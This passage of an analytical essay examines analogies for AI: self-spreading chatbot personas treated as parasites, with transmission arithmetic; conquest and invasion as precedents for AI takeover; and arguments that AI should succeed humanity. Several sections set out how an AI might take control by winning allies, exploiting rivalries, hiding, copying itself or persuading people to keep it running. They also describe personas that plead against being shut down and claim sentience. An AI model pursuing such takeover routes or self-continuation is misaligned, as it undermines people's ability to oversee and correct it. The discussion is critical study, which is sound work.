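Lopez had recorded 115 cases on Reddit when a reader asked for numbers, and she guessed that the total was somewhere between 2,000 and the tens of thousands. Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența Artificială și-a creat propria religie, Spiralismul*, a Romanian report, gives her estimate as about 10,000 at one point in 2025. That would be roughly one in 19,000 of the 190 million daily ChatGPT users she cites.

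There is better evidence that long conversations of this kind can do harm. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyses 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The researchers found delusional thinking in 15.5 per cent of the users' messages, and found that the chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2 per cent of theirs. But the researchers chose people who had been harmed, many of them through a support group, so the figures apply only to cases that went badly. The figures also don't measure whether the harm helps anything spread.

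### Raymond Douglas and the text as the parasite

*Persona Parasitology* (Raymond Douglas, 2026) starts from the idea that if the personas really are a kind of parasite, parasitology should predict how they will change. Douglas first identifies the replicator, which is whatever is copied with variation, so that selection can act on it. He thinks the replicator is an underlying pattern of information, which can exist in a chatbot's conversation, a Reddit post or a person's head, and that the persona is only a symptom of it, as a cough is a symptom of influenza. He compares the pattern to a virus because it cannot act alone. In a footnote, he suggests that an even better match might be prions, which are misfolded proteins that can arise spontaneously and then make other proteins misfold in the same way.

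A persona's character is therefore a poor guide to the danger. A persona may express only friendship while belonging to a pattern that spreads by exhausting its users. If people are more likely to pass on messages from a chatbot that begs them not to let it die, such pleas will become common whether or not anything is suffering. Douglas concludes that a persona's good intentions are no reason to drop caution, but not that people should ignore what personas say about themselves.

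He then asks how each route of transmission would affect virulence, the harm that a parasite does to its host:

| Route | What happens | Biological counterpart | Harm to users that Douglas expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ongoing relationship | One person keeps returning to the persona for weeks or months | Direct contact | Low, perhaps even a benefit |
| Evangelism | The user posts seeds and founds communities | An intermediary, such as a mosquito | Higher, but a visibly unwell user persuades fewer people |
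| Training data | Posted texts influence later models | Contaminated soil or water | Potentially the highest, since the user is no longer needed |
| AI to AI | Chatbots pass the pattern to each other | Direct contact between AI systems | Unclear, since nothing selects against harm to humans |

### The trade-off behind the table

Epidemiologists have a standard model for this kind of reasoning, which Roy Anderson and Robert May developed around 1980. It uses the number R0, the average number of new hosts that one infected host infects in a population where nobody has had the disease yet:

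R0 = b(v)N / (m + g + v)

N is the number of available hosts, and b is the rate of transmission to each of them. An infection ends when the host dies of other causes (at rate m), recovers (at rate g), or dies of the infection (at rate v, the virulence). The sum of these rates is in the denominator because an infection that ends sooner has less time to spread. The transmission rate b depends on v, since a parasite that takes more from its host can usually make more copies of itself.

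If b grows as the square root of v, each further increase in virulence adds less transmission, and R0 is proportional to √v / (m + g + v). Setting the derivative with respect to v to zero gives m + g + v = 2v, so R0 peaks at v = m + g. The parasite with the highest R0 therefore kills half the hosts it infects.

For chatbots, v would be the rate at which the pattern itself stops people from spreading it, for instance because they end up in hospital or lose their accounts. Let m be 0.1 a month and g be 0.9 a month, so that m + g is 1, and let b(v)N be 4√v new hosts a month:

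| Virulence v (per month) | New hosts per month while active | Average months active | R0 | R0 if a text spreads the pattern for half a month whatever happens to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.4 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 4 |
| 16 | 16 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 8 |

The fourth column peaks at v = 1. The mildest and harshest strains both die out, because each infected host passes them on to fewer than one other on average. Something similar happened after Australia released the myxoma virus in 1950 to control its rabbits. The original strain killed more than 99 per cent of infected rabbits, but within a few years somewhat less lethal strains had become the most common, because their hosts lived longer and mosquitoes had more time to pick up the virus.

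In the last column, new hosts catch the pattern from a text that stays online for a fixed time L, here half a month. R0 is then b(v)NL, with no v in a denominator, so higher virulence no longer lowers R0, and the strain that died out in the fourth column now does best. This is why Douglas worries more about manifestos in training data than about private relationships.

The result assumes that a single upload is enough to keep a pattern spreading. If users must keep posting to maintain the supply of texts, a pattern that loses them early still reaches fewer new hosts, however long each text stays online. The last column also assumes that more harmful patterns spread faster. If harm did not help transmission, selection would neither favor nor oppose it. Douglas thinks that a dramatic breakdown might attract attention and so help a pattern spread, but nobody has measured b or v for any chatbot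 persona.

Even where the restraint works, it limits only harm that interrupts transmission. Someone who neglects their job and friends to post more is worse off, but v doesn't include that harm. Douglas also sees this danger and describes personas that win as much devotion as possible without quite making their users unable to function.

### Four predictions and what has happened since

Douglas made four predictions, so that people could check later how much the comparison captures:

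1. Within about a year, distinct strains would appear that specialise in different routes, websites or kinds of people.
2. Features that help transmission, such as requests for continuity and AI rights, would persist across models, while arbitrary ones such as spirals and alchemical symbols would drift.
3. If companies suppressed the personas, subtler ones would appear within months.
4. Harm would split into two groups, with many mild cases, some severe ones and fewer in between. He was least sure of this one.

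He considered the first the easiest to refute. Evidence against strong selection would include personas that still looked much alike in late 2026, or individual personas that used several routes at once. He allowed that specialisation might take longer if the phenomenon stayed small, but then parasitology would not be a very useful guide.

As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published the measurement that would settle this. It would require a large set of personas from different dates, sorted by how they spread and how much harm they did. Existing reports cover how many accounts remain active. In March 2026, CivAI stated that about half of the accounts Lopez was tracking had stopped posting about the Spiral since August 2025. SMARTmania's summary of *The Verge*'s August 2026 feature also says about half are still active, but links the decline to OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT in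 February 2026. Many accounts had almost no readers.

These reports describe a shrinking phenomenon, with the same vocabulary and the same advocacy of AI rights across models, and do not mention specialised strains. This is only weak evidence against the first prediction, because the descriptions rest largely on cases from 2025 and journalists were not looking for strains. Lopez's original cases also often combined several routes, with one dyad spreading seeds, running a forum and writing for future training data. Douglas's view requires those activities to separate over time, which no one has shown. On the third prediction, Știrile ProTV reports that newer models are more cautious about the Spiral but not immune to it, which may just mean that companies have partly succeeded.

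Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened at the end of January 2026, provided a small test of the AI-to-AI route. *Prophet bots* (Hyde, 2026) reports that it had 1.5 million registered accounts within four days and that its agents seemed to have created a religion called Crustafarianism. *Mind Viruses* (2026) examines a Moltbook post that asked agents to copy its text into all their later posts and to save this rule in their memory. Seven automated accounts produced most of the traffic that made the post look like a successful chain letter, and activity soon died down when they stopped. The post had spread by one step at most, which puts its R0 in the model well below 1.

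Douglas listed several ways the comparison could mislead even if it was broadly right. Texts can recombine freely, so strains may not stay distinct as biological lineages do. Language models can do something like reasoning, and might work out how to spread without waiting for selection. Companies can fight the spread by retraining models and changing their platforms, whereas rabbits have no such means of fighting a virus. Companies also replace models every few months, so a pattern may lose its host before it can adapt.

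*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) provides some evidence for this last point. It audited how chatbots respond to conversation starters about mania, conspiracies and similar themes, including one with typical spiral language. It found that the behaviour of GPT-5, as developers access it, completely reversed between August and October. A parasite whose host changed that much in two months would have little chance to adapt.

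### Do the patterns evolve at all?

A reader of Douglas's post objected that these entities do not evolve by Darwinian selection. Training adjusts a language model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to predict text or earn rewards. Computers then copy the weights without errors, so selection has no variation to act on. This is correct about models, but Douglas's replicator is the text, which varies because people edit seeds before passing them on.

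A more serious difficulty is that similar personas need not be related. Biologists infer common descent when two organisms share many arbitrary features, because both are unlikely to have acquired them independently. Chatbots could easily do so, because companies train them on much the same text. *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* (2026), a pseudonymous blog post, makes this point about "the Ache", the personas' term for having no memory between conversations. Lopez was struck by how many personas used it. The blogger proposes training two otherwise identical models, one with the online Spiral material and one without, and asking both neutral questions about the gap between chats. Nobody seems to have done this, and it would be expensive.

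Lopez's own work also suggests that the personas can arise without seeds. TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* reports that she brought out similar behaviour in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model whose training data end in August 2024, before the boom, so it cannot have learned the behaviour from the posts of 2025. CivAI's page likewise describes GPT-4o producing the ideas without a seed and with little prompting. If most personas arose without seeds, the Spiral is more like a weakness that many models share than an epidemic, and the equation for R0 describes only the minority that came from seeds.

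Sycophancy might then explain most of the harm. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a user who updates beliefs perfectly in response to evidence, and finds that a chatbot that favours agreeable answers can still lead that user into false certainty. Companies create this bias when they train chatbots on users' approval, because people tend to approve of answers they agree with. This explanation doesn't require anything to replicate, and it also fits the fact that the Spiral declined along with GPT-4o, the model that started the vast majority of the cases Lopez found.

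Douglas can reply that prions also arise spontaneously and still spread. To show that selection also matters, someone would have to trace which seeds descend from which and find that the variants people copied most left the most descendants. Researchers can trace infections this way when they control the whole population, as in *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), where a few AI agents do most of the spreading. No such family tree exists for the Reddit personas, although many of the posts are public and dated.

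### Infected or persuaded?

Another objection is that the comparison leaves out the users' reasons. In the comments on Lopez's post, a reader pointed out that these people may believe they are helping sentient beings in distress. If so, they post strange texts out of mistaken but understandable altruism, whereas a host doesn't usually choose to help its parasite. The reader imagined an account of Christianity that describes an unusual text infecting people, who then put up large buildings to read it aloud in, but never mentions that Christians believe the text is true.

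Lopez answered that consent makes no difference, because a cordyceps fungus would still be a parasite even if the infected ant felt happy and wanted to share the feeling. She agreed that many users acted out of altruism and curiosity, but thought that the personas had also made them overestimate their own importance. Another commenter defended leaving beliefs out, arguing that the personas that spread best will claim to be conscious and to deserve rights whether or not this is true, so one can study their spread without settling the question.

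The first reader made the strongest point in the exchange by replying that we need psychology to explain why one text spreads and another doesn't, because the explanation has to mention what people find moving, flattering or urgent. Without psychology, nobody could estimate b for a new text in advance. We can use the equation to work out what follows once b and v are known, which is more than a plain description of chatbots offers, but parasitology can't supply their values. The objection doesn't refute Lopez's criterion, since a persona can harm a willing user, but it does affect what would help. Someone who acts on mistaken beliefs can change their mind when they hear a good argument, and one user whom Lopez quotes gave up the whole framework after a different company's chatbot challenged it.

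### Could the relationship become mutualism?

Parasites sometimes become mutualists, which benefit their hosts as well as themselves. Douglas thinks AI personas might do the same, because a persona that is good for its user may last longer and find more users. He hopes people could steer selection this way, but admits it is hard to tell which measures would do so and which would only favour personas that avoid detection. He also warns that a pattern can produce personas that look helpful simply because such personas spread well.

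The evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg go much further in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025). They ask whether humans and AI might become so dependent on each other that natural selection would act on the combination, an idea they present as speculative. Something similar happened with mitochondria, which supply most of the energy in our cells. They descend from free-living bacteria but can no longer live on their own.

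The history of mitochondria suggests that AI would be less likely to harm its users if its spread depended on their welfare. A mother passes mitochondria to her children in her egg cells, so a mitochondrion that ruined her chances of having children would usually disappear with her. Today's chatbots don't depend on any particular person in this way, because if one user has a breakdown, the company can still sell the same model to others.

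The philosopher Rachael Brown and the evolutionary biologist Robert Brooks describe a change in the opposite direction in *Smartphones: Parts of Our Minds? Or Parasites?* (2025). They argue that phones, which began as mutualists that helped people find their way and keep in touch, became more parasitic as apps competed for attention. Some philosophers hold that a phone is part of its owner's mind, much as the opponent in *Erewhon* called a spade a longer forearm. Brown and Brooks reply that many apps serve companies and advertisers against the owner's interests.

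Brown and Brooks look to coral reefs for ways to reverse this. Small cleaner fish eat parasites off larger fish, but sometimes cheat by biting off healthy tissue or mucus. The larger fish feels the bite and chases the cleaner away or goes elsewhere, which keeps most cleaners from cheating much. A phone's owner, however, often cannot tell when an app is exploiting them, and even an owner who can tell may find it hard to give up the phone. Brown and Brooks therefore doubt that individual choices will be enough, and argue for collective action to restrict what the companies may do.

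## AI as an invader or enemy force

People who compare AI to an invader rather than a parasite usually want their listeners to prepare for its arrival. They may have in mind aliens, the European conquerors of the sixteenth century, invasive species, or an enemy army. These invaders win in different ways, so they would require different preparations.

### Aliens who announce their arrival

Stephen Hawking and three other scientists published a well-known version of the alien analogy in 2014 (Hawking, Tegmark and colleagues, 2014). If a superior alien civilization texted to say it would arrive in a few decades, they wrote, people would hardly reply that they would leave the lights on, yet humanity was treating AI more or less that way. Stuart Russell, another of the four, changed the joke slightly in *Human Compatible*. In TIME's retelling, the aliens email to say that they will arrive in 30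 to 50 years and receive an automatic reply that humanity is out of the office.

In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton compared AI to aliens that had already landed, and said people hadn't quite realized it because "they speak very good English", according to The Spectator's *Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead*. In a later interview, which Keen On's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton warns that We're Creating 'Alien Beings'* summarises, he argued that people should be as concerned as if they had spotted an invasion fleet through a telescope.

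Such a fleet would be dangerous because its crew would have far better technology than ours and aims that had developed without any contact with us. AI companies are trying to build systems with superior capabilities, and current models already work in partly unfamiliar ways. In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced how one of the company's models added 36 and 59. One set of internal steps estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had done this, the model described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school, which shows that fluent English is a poor guide to how a model works.

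Companies build AI systems on Earth, train them on human writing and then adjust them to human preferences, so AI does not share an alien invader's separate origin. *X-Risks and S-Risks From Alien Invasion* (2025), a blog post, objects to the comparison because people can shape AI in ways they could never shape an alien civilization. Hinton's own advice also relies on people being able to shape AI. According to *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he wants developers to make AIs that care about people, and he compares training data to a child's reading, asking whether anyone would teach a child to read from the diaries of serial killers.

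The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus denies that there are any new beings. Lichtenberg quotes his reply to Hinton that researchers are creating "interactive fiction", which predicts the language of actual beings. This is a serious objection to the claim that AI systems have experiences. It is less reassuring about safety, because a program that imitates a thief could still empty bank accounts if given access to them.

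People have advance notice of AI, as they do of the alien fleet in Russell's story. But the fleet will come whatever people do, while advanced AI will arrive only if somebody builds it. The story illustrates complacency well, but it gives no evidence that AI is dangerous, because it assumes that the aliens are superior.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about superintelligent AI, puts humans in the AI's place in his 2008 story *That Alien Message*. The stars start to change in a pattern, and a civilization of very clever people tries to decode it. They notice that the first 32 signals differ from the next 32 in only seven places, so the sender cannot have compressed the message much. In Arthur Frost's later video adaptation, the people discover that they live in a simulation and spend what to them is millions of years studying their alien creators. They then exploit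 weaknesses in the aliens' systems to make self-replicating machines, and escape.

The people in the story are dangerous because they have far more time to think than their creators. If AI had the same advantage, a narrow channel between it and the outside world would protect people less than they expect, because they would judge how much a message reveals by how much they could learn from it themselves. Someone who knew only that AI is clever might not have predicted this. But thinking can't replace every experiment, and having more time to think doesn't speed up a chemical reaction. Unlike the people in the story, a language model has also read a great deal about its makers, which makes it less foreign and probably better at persuading them.

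The historian Yuval Noah Harari compares AI to immigrants. At the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026, he spoke of AI immigrants that "can travel at the speed of light without any need of visas", according to The Christian Post's *Historian Yuval Harari warns AI will take over religion, law and jobs* (2026). He said people often worry that immigrants will take jobs, change the culture or be politically disloyal. He was not sure this was true of all human immigrants, but he was sure it would be true of AI. According to Nasha Niva, he means by disloyalty that AIs will probably serve companies and governments in the United States or China instead of the country where they work.

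The worry about jobs has a better basis for AI than for human immigrants, because a company can run a million copies of an AI that needs neither food nor a home. Each immigrant can do only one person's work, and creates work for others by renting a home and buying food. This difference doesn't depend on the AI coming from abroad. Harari's remark about visas is an exaggeration, since Italy's data-protection authority got OpenAI to close ChatGPT to Italian users for about four weeks in 2023. His comparison is most useful for a legal question he raises. If one country recognised AIs as legal persons and let them run companies, other countries would have to decide whether to deal with those companies.

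### Conquest by a few hundred men

Hawking also compared an alien visit to Columbus's arrival in America, which turned out badly for the people already there (Preposterous Universe, *Hawking*, 2010). Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, examined the history more closely in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, a 2020 post for the research group AI Impacts. He argued against the view that an AI could take over the world only if it first became stronger than everyone else combined.

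Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and 13 horses, and conquered the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, within about two years. Francisco Pizarro invaded the larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, and some of his opponents had more cannon, but by 1513 he had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean.

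In a talk later that year, Kokotajlo, in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, described military takeover as a diplomatic process of convincing people to obey you. A conqueror can start small, because each victory brings allies for the next battle. Cortés took the Aztec emperor hostage, lost the capital when its people rose against him, and came back with about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local allies. Several things helped the conquerors, and an AI could have some of them:

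| Advantage | How it helped | Could an AI have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Local allies | States that resented Aztec rule supplied nearly all of Cortés's troops | Yes, if people took its advice or its money, or hoped to use it against their rivals |
| Divided opponents | Pizarro arrived as a civil war was ending and captured the winner | Yes, since companies and governments already compete |
| Experience | The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, and Pizarro could copy Cortés | Only second-hand, though Kokotajlo thinks greater intelligence might make up for it |
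| Technology | Steel, horses and better ships helped, but the invaders could still be killed | Perhaps, through hacking, or software that aims weapons better |
| Disease | Smallpox killed vast numbers of Americans and few Spaniards | An AI cannot catch smallpox, but it would need an epidemic to exploit |

The longest argument in the comments was about disease. Matthew Barnett, the critic of AI risk analogies, argued that it was the main reason for the Spanish victories and that Kokotajlo had barely mentioned it. He pointed out that Europeans failed to conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African states had no better technology than the Aztecs or Incas. Africans already had some immunity to European diseases, while Europeans died of malaria until they had quinine.

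Kokotajlo replied that disease had not helped Afonso. He added that even if disease had cut the Americans' strength by 90 per cent, a small force would have beaten a region 1,000 times its size instead of 10,000 times, which is still remarkable. Barnett thought this arithmetic was wrong, because a society that loses 90 per cent of its people also loses its chain of command, and therefore loses far more than 90 per cent of its power. Kokotajlo added the caveat that such conquests happen in times of chaos, then withdrew it after reading three long history books.

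The order of events gives each of them some support. Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520, after Cortés had captured one emperor, but it killed another before the final siege. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed the emperor before Pizarro arrived, and the struggle over the succession became a civil war. Disease thus helped create the divisions that Pizarro exploited. An AI might find similar divisions without an epidemic. An AI that could cause an epidemic would be dangerous whether or not it resembled Cortés in other ways.

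Historians also dispute the idea that a few Spaniards conquered Mexico alone. A commenter on Kokotajlo's talk cited Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) and pointed out that many of the peoples of Mexico were enemies of one another and sought allies against the strongest local power. After the victory, the Spanish mostly kept local rulers and the existing system of tribute, and took much longer to gain direct control. This makes the conquest less miraculous, but it fits Kokotajlo's emphasis on diplomacy rather well.

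His examples are also all successes, so they show that a small force can sometimes win, but not how often. When someone asked about failures, he guessed that half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in Mexico, marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four of the expedition's members reached Mexico.

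A particularly important difference is that the Aztecs and Incas could not reach the conquerors' ships and home ports, while an AI runs on computers in countries whose people could switch them off. To keep running, it would need to hide, copy itself or persuade enough people to leave it on. The comparison suggests watching for this kind of persuasion, since people who rely on AI advisers could defeat people who don't and then find that the advisers are in charge. Describing AI simply as very intelligent would direct more attention to new weapons.

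### Species that people bring with them

Biologists also study invasions, in a field that grew out of Charles Elton's *The Ecology of Invasions by Animals and Plants* (1958). They usually call a species invasive if people brought it from elsewhere and it spreads fast and does harm. An invasive species is a better analogy for AI than a fleet from space, because people are responsible for the arrival of both.

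Three things often help an invasive species. It may have left its natural enemies behind, as prickly pear cactus had when settlers brought it to Australia. By the 1920s the cactus covered more than 20 million hectares. The government then released an Argentine moth whose caterpillars ate most of it. An invasive species may also breed quickly, so that a few survivors can become a large population before anyone reacts. And it may arrive where people have recently disturbed the habitat, for instance by ploughing, which removes established competitors.

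An AI system that spread without permission would have some of these advantages. Computers can copy it much faster than any animal breeds, though a large model needs expensive processors, which are easier to guard than soil. Much of the world's software is insecure, and many institutions are changing quickly to accommodate AI, which is a little like disturbed ground. Its enemies would include security engineers and other AI systems, but nobody knows how effective they would be.

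Most introduced species fail. According to a rule of thumb that Mark Williamson and Alastair Fitter described in 1996, about one in ten imported species appears in the wild, one in ten of those establishes itself, and one in ten of those becomes a pest, which makes one pest per thousand imports. The rule is rough, and later research found that about half of the vertebrate species introduced from Europe to North America, or vice versa, established themselves.

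Even when most introduced species fail to become pests, many introductions can make at least one pest likely. If each species that reaches the wild has a 1 per cent chance of becoming a pest, 100 such species have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). People released starlings in North America several times without lasting success before about 60 birds released in New York's Central Park in 1890 started a population that grew to many millions. Similarly, a run of harmless AI releases would be weak evidence that the next one is safe, especially if the next one is more capable. But copies of one model are not independent attempts, and nobody has a failure rate for AI comparable to the one ecologists have for birds.

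Ecologists disagree about the language of invasion. Nineteenth-century British botanists took the terms "native" and "alien" from the law on migrants, according to an Aeon essay by a philosopher of science. The essay accepts that some introduced species do terrible damage but argues that others are part of nature's adaptation to a changing planet, and that automatic hostility to newcomers makes it harder to tell which are which. The word "alien" describes where a species comes from, and only about a tenth of the species established in new places are known to be harmful. Calling an AI alien likewise tells us little about whether it is dangerous.

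Undark's *Invasion Metaphors in Conservation Biology Pose Real-World Risk* cites a 2018 paper by Cynthia Taylor and Bryan Dewsbury, who argued that invasion metaphors blur facts with values and encourage militaristic responses. It also describes a 2025 dispute over comparing biological invasions with human migration. One group of scientists argued in *Biological Reviews* that the parallels were worth exploring. Others replied in *BioScience* that the comparison was scientifically flawed and open to political misuse. Laura Meyerson, who helped write the reply, explained that invasion science only ever treats people as the ones who introduce species.

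The ecologist Daniel Simberloff argued in 2003 that accusing opponents of introduced species of xenophobia was unfair, since most wanted to prevent environmental harm. But he also described how the Nazis linked their campaign against foreign plants to their persecution of people. Harari's comparison could similarly link opposition to AI with hostility toward migrants, because he explains the dangers of AI through fears about them. People who repeat the phrase "AI immigrants" can easily leave out his caveat that these fears may not be true of human immigrants.

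### Rogue agents and arms races

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A *Fortune* headline called this a "rogue AI attack", and *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*, published by Common Dreams, said that hundreds of agents had "escaped confinement". In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a swarm of agents could within months be capable of "taking over" the internet, according to *How AI could put humanity at risk*, an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times. Some experts told the Associated Press that this was far-fetched. One security researcher who advises OpenAI dismissed doomsday scenarios in general as science fiction that helps AI companies recruit.

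Words such as "rogue", "escape" and "enemy" imply a motive as well as a failure. A rogue soldier has turned against his own side, and a prisoner who escapes wanted to be free. An enemy army is dangerous because it wants to defeat you, coordinates its forces and changes its plans when you block them. AI agents may well coordinate and adapt too, but they could do great harm without hostility, as a rival species could.

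Comparing AI to an enemy is still useful to people who design safeguards, because it leads them to plan for an adversary that looks for the weakest point, not just for likely accidents. Against such an adversary, a fence with one gap in a thousand metres is almost as bad as no fence. Safeguards that pass random tests may likewise fail against an AI system that searches for ways around its restrictions, whether or not it intends harm.

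Military language also leaves it unclear whether the enemy is the AI itself or a rival country that uses AI as a weapon. According to the Los Angeles Times story, many researchers think the danger lies in people, nations or groups using AI to destroy their adversaries. "Arms race" can also mean competition for profit between companies, as in Nolan (2025), *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*. A speaker can easily switch from one enemy to another, although they call for opposite policies. If the enemy is a rival country, it makes sense to develop AI faster and keep the results secret, but if it is AI itself, it makes sense to slow down together and share safety findings.

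A simple example shows why. Two countries, A and B, each choose whether to develop AI carefully or to rush. The numbers are invented and show how good each outcome is for A. In the last two columns, any rush also brings a 50 per cent chance that both countries lose control of AI and end up with nothing:

| A's choice | Only B is a danger; B is careful | Only B is a danger; B rushes | AI is also a danger; B is careful | AI is also a danger; B rushes |
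|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Rush | 8 | 3 | 4 | 1.5 |

If only B is a danger, A does better by rushing, whatever B does. If AI is also a danger, A does better by being careful, but only if B is careful too and the chance of losing control is above 37.5 per cent. At 37.5 per cent, rushing is worth 8 × (1 − 0.375) = 5, the same as being careful. If A counts losing control as −20 instead of 0, the threshold falls to about 11 per cent. Agreement is possible above the threshold, but each country still needs to know that the other is keeping to it.

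Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh warned about the language of racing in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They argued that even if nobody was racing, this language could make countries more suspicious and less willing to talk. It could also start a real race, in which developers neglected safety to stay ahead, and there would be further dangers if somebody won. Stone raised a similar concern about safety in 2026.

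Some people hope that a common enemy would bring countries together. Ronald Reagan told the United Nations in 1987 that the world's differences would quickly vanish if it faced an alien threat. Fakti's *Geoffrey Hinton* reports Hinton's more modest argument that no country would want AI to get out of control in another, so all have a reason to share safety knowledge. In October 2026, Hinton joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI, according to Constantin's *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (2026).

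The conquest of Mexico is a discouraging precedent for this hope. The people of Tlaxcala had fought Cortés and knew how dangerous he was, but they joined him because the Aztecs were an older enemy. According to TeamDay's *Yuval Noah Harari*, Harari tells a similar story about mercenaries who fought well for a rich but divided country and then took it over, and he fears that leaders who expect AI to fight their wars have not considered that it could do the same. A government would find it easier to resist using AI this way if it could check what its rivals were doing. Inspectors could probably find and count large data centres, as they once counted missile silos, but they would find it much harder to tell what the computers inside were training.

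## AI as humanity's successor

People who call AI humanity's successor usually have in mind an heir that humans hand the world to, rather than an invader that takes it from them. They therefore worry less about keeping AI out than about bringing it up well. Samuel Butler predicted in 1863 that machines would succeed humanity, then called for war to prevent it. Most of the roboticists, computer scientists and philosophers who have taken up the idea since the 1980s view it more favorably than he did.

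### Three claims in one word

The word "successor" can express three different claims:

- **Forecast:** AI will take over humanity's leading place in the world.
- **Descent:** AI comes from us much as children come from their parents, or at least inherits something important from us.
- **Welcome:** we should be glad of this, or even help to bring it about.

An AI could take over from humanity without inheriting anything that matters to us, just as Spanish viceroys succeeded the Aztec emperors without being their heirs. Descent doesn't make a successor welcome either. The Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius left his empire to his son Commodus, who ruled so badly that his own household had him strangled. Predicting that AI will succeed us also doesn't justify welcoming it, just as a doctor who expects a patient to die isn't recommending it.

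Some people who expect AI to take control of humanity's future would prefer another outcome. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an employee of a big AI company who expects a benevolent AI to rule over humanity. He said this was "not my preferred outcome", only better than everyone dying. The essay helped to popularise the word "handoverism", which Parekh (2026) defines as the idea that humanity "will, or should" hand control of its future to AI. That definition covers people who expect the handover with regret, as this employee does, as well as people who are eager for it.

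### Moravec's mind children

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the best-known argument from descent in *Mind Children* (1988) and took it further in *Robot* (1999). It goes roughly like this:

1. People inherit culture as well as genes, and most of what humans can now do comes from culture.
2. Intelligent machines will be able to inherit all of our culture and develop it much faster than we can.
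3. They will therefore be our children in the way that matters most.
4. Parents should give their children every advantage and not stand in their way.
5. So humanity should help the machines and, in the words of *Robot*, "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

Moravec also thought some people could join the machines. In *Mind Children* he imagines a robot surgeon that scans a patient's brain layer by layer and replaces each layer with a simulation, until the patient's mind runs on a computer. He believed the patient would survive, because he thought a person was a pattern and not a particular piece of matter. Philosophers disagree about this view, but the argument above doesn't depend on it, since machines could learn our culture without copying anybody's brain.

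The comparison of AI to humanity's children is weak support for the claim that humans should give way to AI. Parents make way for their children mainly because they grow old and die, and healthy parents aren't expected to die so that their children can inherit. Humanity doesn't age as a person does, because new people keep replacing the old ones, so the usual reason parents make way doesn't apply to it. The comparison might still give people a reason to be fond of AI.

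### Sutton's argument that succession is inevitable

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, gave a talk called "AI Succession" in 2023. Clark (2023), in *Import AI 340*, summarises the talk as a forecast that machines will surpass humans and then replace them as the main force behind progress. Sutton thought humans could arrange a "comfortable retirement" for themselves if they managed the change carefully, and he did not expect the machines to kill anyone.

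Two years later he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel why he thinks that succession is bound to happen:

1. No government or organisation dominates the world, and people do not agree on how to run it.
2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence but will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

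He concluded that either AI or humans augmented by AI will inevitably take over. Patel accepted all four premises, but at least two of them are open to doubt. Even without a world government, countries have refrained from cloning people, although cloning promises far less money and military power than AI does. The last premise resembles the gorilla problem and has the same gap, because an intelligent system will seek power only if it has goals that power would serve. The argument also gives no date, so it is hard to say what would refute it.

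Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, accepts that machines will surpass humans at practically everything, but denies that they must replace us. His main reason is that people want to survive, so no investor will make money from a replacement for humanity. He then considers the objection that people might hand over one task at a time without ever deciding to replace themselves. That seems a serious possibility, since tractors replaced horses on American farms even though getting rid of horses was not what farmers were paying for.

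The augmented humans in Sutton's conclusion also make a great difference, because a world run by cleverer people would still have people in it. Scott Alexander's essay *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024) gives a reason to doubt that they would stay ahead of AI for long. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat a program alone, but now the grandmaster adds nothing.

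Sutton has a separate argument for welcoming the change. He told Patel that, from the point of view of the universe, the arrival of AI ranks with the formation of stars and planets and the origin of life. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, he said, while designers can understand what they make and so can change it faster. He said AIs will eventually design other AIs. He thinks people should be proud of starting this. In the abstract of *The future of AI*, a February 2026 talk, he recommends "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

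But a great stage in the history of the universe need not be good for those who live through it. More than two billion years ago, bacteria began to fill the air with oxygen, which probably poisoned many other microbes and much later made animals possible. Whether that was good depends on whether we consider the interests of the animals or the microbes, because the universe has no point of view of its own.

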